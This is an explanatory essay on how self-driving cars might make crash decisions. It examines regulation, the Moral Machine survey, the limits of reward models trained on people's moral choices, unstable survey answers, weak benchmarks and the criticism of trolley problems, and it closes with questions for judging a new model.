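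Under the EU regulation, a car must obey the traffic rules of the country it is driving in. Whether the boy is crossing illegally may therefore depend on the EU country, but the car still cannot give weight to his age. The British draft also calls for vehicles to be designed for the territory where they operate. Clinch and Chamberlayne argue in *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport* that vehicles authorised in Britain must be able to adapt to other countries' road laws too. A proposed amendment to the UN's draft guidance, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would have manufacturers explain how they apply the standard of a "competent and careful human driver", taking national differences into account.

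Adapting a car to local law and driving habits is easy to defend. Data on how closely local drivers follow each other, or how often pedestrians cross against the signal, can help the car predict their movements better and hurt fewer people. Local opinion about whose death would matter least doesn't improve those predictions, so weighting lives by it needs a separate justification. Giving everyone at risk an equal say cannot justify treating some of them as worth less. Age is the only personal feature that a country might reasonably argue for using, but designers could not use it in any vehicle that the EU regulation covers.

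## Why a model that predicts choices can still mislead

A reward model could predict people's crash choices almost perfectly and still be a poor guide to what a car should do. Accurate predictions do not show whether people are right, why they choose as they do, or whether they would choose the same way next week. An accuracy score also means little if nobody else has used the same test.

### Agreement is not justification

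Basing a policy on a prediction requires two premises, first that most people would choose, say, to hit the barrier, and second that a car should do what most people would choose. More data and a larger network can make a designer surer of the first premise, but they have no bearing on the second.

Ranking models by accuracy can favour the worse policy. Suppose 60% of respondents would run over a homeless man to spare a company director. A model that always runs over the homeless man matches 60% of their choices, while one that treats the two men equally by tossing a coin matches 50% on average.

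In *When AI Ethics Goes Astray*, a talk about autonomous vehicles, the philosopher Hubert Etienne called the approach behind the Moral Machine deeply incompatible with moral inquiry. More broadly, he sees a danger to democracies in computational social choice, the study of how programs can combine many people's preferences into one decision. According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, he argues that the Moral Machine experiment's methods were not sound enough to support real automated decisions.

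The 2018 survey can fairly be defended as descriptive, as the same summary suggests, because the researchers recorded what people believe and did not offer the results as a policy for cars. But Etienne's objection still applies to later work that uses the answers to decide how a car acts. Edmond Awad, Sohan Dsouza and Iyad Rahwan worked on both the survey and the voting system of Noothigattu and colleagues, which uses the survey answers to choose whom a car hits. Rathore and Griffith's patent application covers a vehicle that acts on Moral Machine judgements.

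LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, criticises the related practice of using dilemmas to validate a program's decisions. He argues that this misunderstands the purpose of dilemmas. Thomson used the surgeon and bystander cases to find out which differences between cases matter, and she did not start with a set of correct answers. A benchmark needs such a set before testing begins, so a car that scores 95% on trolley problems has matched somebody's answers to questions that philosophers still dispute. LaCroix does accept that dilemmas have some proper uses in machine ethics.

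Etienne goes too far if he means that public choices have no place in moral inquiry. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong point out in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (2022) that philosophers often test theories against judgements about particular cases. In a method called reflective equilibrium, they revise either their principles or their judgements about cases until the two fit together. Survey answers could be part of that process. But the method relies on considered judgements, and it lets a philosopher reject a judgement that doesn't survive scrutiny. A program that only maximises agreement with respondents can't reject their judgements on those grounds.

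### Different reasons behind the same choices

Suppose the larger group is crossing lawfully in 900 of 1,000 training scenarios, and respondents always save whoever is crossing lawfully. A model that saves the larger group will match 90% of their choices, so it looks like a good account of what they value.

If the designer then removes the correlation, so that the larger group crosses lawfully only half the time, the same model matches 50% of choices. Outside a stadium after a game, where whole crowds cross against the signal, it might match only 10%.

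A program that receives both facts could learn the difference from the 100 scenarios in which the two rules conflict, though those are far less evidence than the size of the dataset suggests. If the program's input leaves out who is crossing lawfully, more scenarios of the same kind won't help.

Good experimental design is the best answer to this problem. The Moral Machine varies legality at random, so larger groups are not systematically more likely than smaller ones to be crossing legally. Researchers can also write new dilemmas to test two explanations against each other, as Agrawal and colleagues did in their preregistered experiments. They divided participants into twelve conditions and collected at least 326 judgements on each dilemma that tested a hypothesis, aiming for a 95% chance of detecting a true effect.

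However, randomisation can separate only the features that researchers thought to include, and people may value the same feature for different reasons. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 people in the United States about which of two patients should receive a donated kidney. Most thought time on the waiting list mattered. Some took a long wait to mean urgent need, some took it to mean years of suffering on dialysis, and others thought whoever had waited longest should in fairness go first. These reasons would lead to different choices if a patient had waited for years in fairly good health.

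The participants also used features in different ways. Some cared how many dependents a patient had, while others cared only whether the patient had any. Half of the 20 participants used thresholds or similar rules that a simple weighted sum cannot represent. Some treated past drinking as a sign of how well a patient would look after a new kidney, and others as a reason to hold the patient responsible for the illness.

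The preference for sparing people who cross legally could also reflect a mixture of reasons. One respondent may blame jaywalkers for the danger they are in, while another may think that people who wait for the signal are entitled to rely on it. Both would usually spare the lawful pedestrian, but they might disagree about whether to spare an adult crossing legally or a toddler who runs out against the signal. The first respondent couldn't blame the toddler, but the second could still think the adult was entitled to rely on the signal.

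Two models that agree in every situation a car will meet are equally good for driving, whatever the reasons behind their predictions. But nobody can test every situation, and a model that has picked up the wrong reason is more likely to fail in a new one.

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, show that a set of choices may not be enough to identify the rule behind it. As a control in their kidney study, they wrote a fixed list of priorities and applied it without error to the comparisons that participants had seen. They fitted a separate model to the answers for each session. Although the same rule produced every answer, two of these models agreed on average on only 88% to 90% of all possible comparisons.

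### Answers that change from week to week

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong note that people expect more consistency from moral judgements than from choices such as what to eat. If someone says on Monday that a car should spare the child and on Friday that it should spare the adult in the same case, at least one answer is wrong. A survey that asks only once records whichever answer the person gives that day, which may be the wrong one.

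Boerstler and colleagues asked people to compare kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, including six that appeared every time, with the order of the patients and their features varied to make them harder to recognise. In the larger of their two studies, 82 people signed up and 52 gave enough answers to analyse.

Participants went against their own usual choice at most 1% of the time on three easy comparisons, but 12% to 14% of the time on three comparisons that divided the group. Only five of the 52 gave the same answer every time on each of the six.

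Carelessness is probably not the main reason people answered inconsistently. On the three divisive comparisons, people took longer when they went against their usual choice. In one of them, these answers took an average of 13.7 seconds, compared with 9.1 seconds for answers that matched their usual choice. People also changed their answers more often when the two patients had similar scores under their fitted weights.

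This is a problem for anyone fitting a reward model, because close calls reveal the most about where a person's choice would switch from one option to the other. The problem could be worse in active learning, where a program picks each question based on how informative the answer is likely to be. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) concludes that designers need to consider how much people's answers are likely to vary before using active learning.

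In the larger study, models fitted to different sessions of the same person agreed on about 80% of possible comparisons, while models fitted to different people agreed on about 73%. Choices therefore seem to vary almost as much between one person's sessions as between people. The true gap is probably larger, because the models of different people used data from all their sessions, which reduced random error.

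In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) ran a similar study with more people. Of 1,410 participants, 404 passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions. On average, they changed their answers to repeated comparisons 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the comparison involved more trade-offs.

The researchers also fitted a Bradley–Terry model with a neural network to each person's choices. The model's error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the 153 people whose answers and decision rules both changed a lot than for the 147 people who were steady in both. Its predictions for the less steady group also tended to get worse as time passed after training.

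Some participants relied on fewer features in later sessions, perhaps because they were tired or because they had worked out what mattered most to them. A designer would want to ignore a change caused by tiredness and follow one that came from clearer priorities, but can't tell from the choices alone which kind occurred.

The interviews suggest that reflection changes some people's minds. While explaining their reasoning, four of the 20 participants revised an opinion about whether a feature mattered. One had dismissed a patient's ability to work, then began to treat it as a sign of quality of life. Six were unsure of some of their decisions. The interviewers did not repeat the questions later, so these numbers don't show how often people would change their answers in a survey.

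None of these kidney studies involved vehicles, and Boerstler and colleagues say the results could be very different for autonomous cars. The closest evidence comes from Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, who gave 288 people, nearly all from the UK, six dilemmas in which one person's death would save five, and asked them again about a week later. The correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.66. In the footbridge case, 10% of people moved from one side of the scale to the other, and in another dilemma 20% did.

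People therefore probably waver somewhat in crash dilemmas, but the kidney percentages are not a good estimate of how much. Choosing between a person and a dog is probably like the easy kidney comparisons, where almost nobody wavered, while choosing between a young jaywalker and an older person crossing legally is probably like the hard ones. Cultural models are also most likely to matter in hard cases like this, so a difference between two countries could partly reflect unstable answers.

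The form of a question can change people's answers in ways other than forcing a choice between victims. In *Moral preference reversals*, Landy, Lemli and colleagues ran six studies with 719 people in total and found that people's view of which of two actions is morally better can reverse when researchers ask in a different but equivalent way.

For a policy that applies to everyone, unstable answers may do less damage than these results suggest. If 60% of people lean towards sparing person A, and everyone goes against their own leaning 14% of the time, a single survey records

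0.6 × 0.86 + 0.4 × 0.14 = 57%

for A, so the majority is the same. But if A's supporters waver 20% of the time and B's only 5%, the survey records 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 50%, a tie. Asking the same people again would help researchers notice the difference. Models of individuals are more exposed, because they have no other people's answers to average out the wavering.

### Few shared tests

Even a model fitted to stable answers is hard to judge if every research team designs its own test. In *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024) reviewed papers published before 4 January 2024. They searched seven databases and kept 62 of the 605 results according to their introduction, but 48 according to their description of the selection process.

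They found that teams rarely used the same test settings. In two papers, researchers trained a "vegan" Pac-Man that was not supposed to eat ghosts. Only one team used a game in which agents had to put rubbish in a bin instead of throwing it at each other. Only tasks about sharing resources fairly had become popular across the field.

Researchers also generally made success too easy by comparing their ethical agents with agents that had no ethics, rather than with agents based on a rival theory. In *Learning to Drive Ethically*, for example, a selfish agent that counted only its own risk achieved about 91% of the full ethical agent's reduction in risk to others. Without this comparison, readers might have credited the whole improvement to concern for others.

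Most of the work that Vishwanath and colleagues reviewed did not specify whose ethics the agent should follow. They warn against "anecdotal ethics", methods built around their developers' own moral sensitivities. They classified some papers as consequentialist only because those papers did not mention explicit rules or norms, so their count of moral theories is less reliable.

Later work has improved on this in some ways. *MoralityGym* gives teams a common set of grid worlds to test on. Thapa, Pradhan, Jasti and their colleagues all built on Ecoffet and Lehman's dilemmas, which makes their agents easier to compare, although these researchers all belong to one group. The selfish agent in *Learning to Drive Ethically* is a more demanding baseline than an agent with no ethics.

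Other recent work has the same problem. Vakili et al. and Mbrice et al. each tested their agents on their own scenarios, so nobody can tell from their results which agent would do better in the same crash. Two studies are too few to show how the whole field has changed since the review.

### Attention to the wrong problem

Some critics think crash models would mislead people even with better tests. Jaques (2019) argues in *Why the moral machine is a monster* that the trolley problem is the wrong tool for thinking about self-driving cars because it misstates the question. JafariNaimi (2017) holds in *Our Bodies in the Trolley's Path* that nobody should program self-driving cars to kill.

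*The Social Impact of Trolley Problems*, a forum post by a software architect, refers readers to JafariNaimi on the potential harm of algorithmic morality and adds its own arguments. In one example, a child falls through an opening in the roof of a road tunnel and lands just in front of a car. The car can hit the child or swerve into a barrier and kill its passengers. The writer thinks the car should simply brake, even though the child will die, and that investigators should then find out why a child could fall into the tunnel and fix the opening. The writer also warns that if a car is able to sacrifice its passengers, someone could trick it into doing so needlessly.

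In a repeated version of the trolley problem, somebody ties the same five people to the track every day, and a bystander saves them each time by diverting the trolley towards a new victim. Each decision, considered alone, saves four lives on balance. By the sixth day, however, six people have died to save five, and nobody has stopped whoever is tying people to the track. A model that scores each dilemma separately would score diverting the trolley as the better choice all six times.

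The Moral Machine similarly narrows the question. In every scenario, the car's brakes have just failed, and respondents can only choose who dies. They cannot say that the manufacturer should have detected the fault, that the car was going too fast, or that the crossing was badly designed. A reward model trained on their answers therefore contains no information about who was responsible for the danger or how to prevent it.

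How much this matters depends on how common real dilemmas are. Suppose the best possible crash policy would halve pedestrian deaths in dilemmas, while lower speeds would prevent 10% of all pedestrian deaths. The crash policy would save more lives only if dilemmas accounted for more than 20% of all pedestrian deaths. That seems very unlikely, given how rarely engineers report encountering dilemmas.

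The comparison supports giving priority to road design and speed, but it doesn't show that research on dilemmas has taken attention away from them. Showing that would require evidence about research funding, regulation or engineers' time. A city can lower its speed limits while researchers study crash policies, and a car still needs a response when prevention fails. The forum post's answer, to brake and not swerve, is also a crash policy, and in the tunnel it protects the passengers rather than the child.

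This criticism is more convincing against models limited to a choice of victims than against models of ordinary traffic, though even the traffic models barely cover who should repair the road.

### Questions to ask about a new model

Four questions help to show what a new model's results are worth:

- *Whose labels does it use?* Check how many people supplied the answers, who wrote the scenarios and whether anyone answered the same question twice. If the labels come from a formula, such as the fewest pedestrians hit, a high score shows only that the agent can follow that formula.
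- *Which baseline does it beat?* Look for a selfish agent, an agent based on a rival moral theory, and a rule simple enough to write in one line. Always swerving left would probably have scored at least as well as the Ethical Decision Head.
- *Which features does it leave out?* Braking, speed, the probability and severity of injury, and the cause of the danger are the first to check. The test should also include cases that break links in the training data, such as larger groups that are crossing illegally.
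- *Which population does it represent?* Compare the people who supplied the choices with the people who will be near the car. Ask for separate results for each country or group, because a good average can hide a model that fails a minority almost completely.
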